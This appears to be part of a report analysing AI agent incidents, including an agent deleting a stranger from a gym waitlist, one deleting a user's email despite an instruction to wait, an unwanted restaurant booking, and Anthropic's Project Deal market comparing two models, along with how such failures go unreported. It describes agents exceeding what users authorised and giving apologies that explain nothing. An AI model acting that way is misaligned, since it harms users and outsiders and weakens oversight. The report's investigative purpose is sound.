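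Reports also leave out most of the tasks that went well. TNW's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* notes that most people have never used an agent, and that the mishaps attract far more attention than the adoption. Benning says hers works perfectly 90% of the time, which is an impression rather than a count but suggests that the unwanted dinner was an exception. In the same Wall Street Journal story, Shalini Dinesh used Muse to organise her son's birthday party. It sent release forms to the parents, found restaurants that could allow for the guests' allergies and chose goody bags, but then treated two children with the same first name as one guest. Dinesh noticed and corrected the list, so the error did no harm.

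Unlike the other cases, Project Deal has a known number of deals, 186. Its failure rate is still unknown, because Anthropic mentions the one duplicate snowboard as an anecdote and does not give a count of unwanted purchases. The survey suggests that most deals were acceptable. Participants rated them close to 4 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and 46% said they would pay for such a service. These results call for some caution, because the participants were volunteers from the company that made the agents, and only 52 of the 69 finished the survey.

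Failures that users don't notice lead reports to understate the problem. In two of the four versions of the market, Anthropic secretly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.5 or the small, less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 as an agent, with equal probability. When both models sold the same item in different versions, Opus got $3.64 more on average; the median price in the market was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

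The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not seem to notice the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of individual deals at 4.06, compared with 4.05 for deals by Opus. Of the 28 participants who had each model once, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Someone who wanted a good price and got a poor one had a real grievance but would not have reported an incident, because the loss was visible only when the versions were compared.

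Similarly, the person at the top of the gym's waitlist never learned why the place had gone, according to TNW, and so could not have reported that an AI agent was involved. The incident became public only because Bird described it, and the press covered it four months after it happened. Harm to outsiders is probably under-reported for this reason. Cases in which the user benefits from the agent's overreach are probably under-reported too, because the user has little motive to complain.

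### Evidence that would identify a cause

Most reports describe the request and the result, but not the steps in between, which are needed to distinguish the causes in the table. For Yue's inbox, the summary that the software wrote during compaction would be decisive. If it contained her instruction to wait, her explanation would be wrong. For Benning's dinner, an investigator would need the exact text in the model's context window when it made the booking. A record of Muse's permissions would confirm what Robb had allowed, but not what he thought he was allowing.

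An agent's own explanation, such as the reply from Yue's agent, cannot replace these records, because a language model can write a fluent apology from the user's complaint alone. Mac's agent told him, "Wrong audience for personal cash—period," which describes the mistake but does not explain why the agent chose that audience.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) compares this situation with aviation and healthcare, where formal reporting systems collect extensive data on accidents and near misses that investigators use to look for root causes. Near misses would be especially useful for AI agents because luck can determine whether the same fault is harmless or expensive. A system that recorded only losses would omit the cases of Benning, who avoided the no-show fees because the restaurant was accommodating, and Dinesh, who happened to check her guest list.

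METR wants AI companies to track incidents systematically and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. According to The Decoder, METR also wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. An investigator who could run the model could restore Yue's instruction to the summary, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the agent still deleted her email. These five cases lack such a test. The investigator would have to repeat it several times, because a language model can act differently on the same input.
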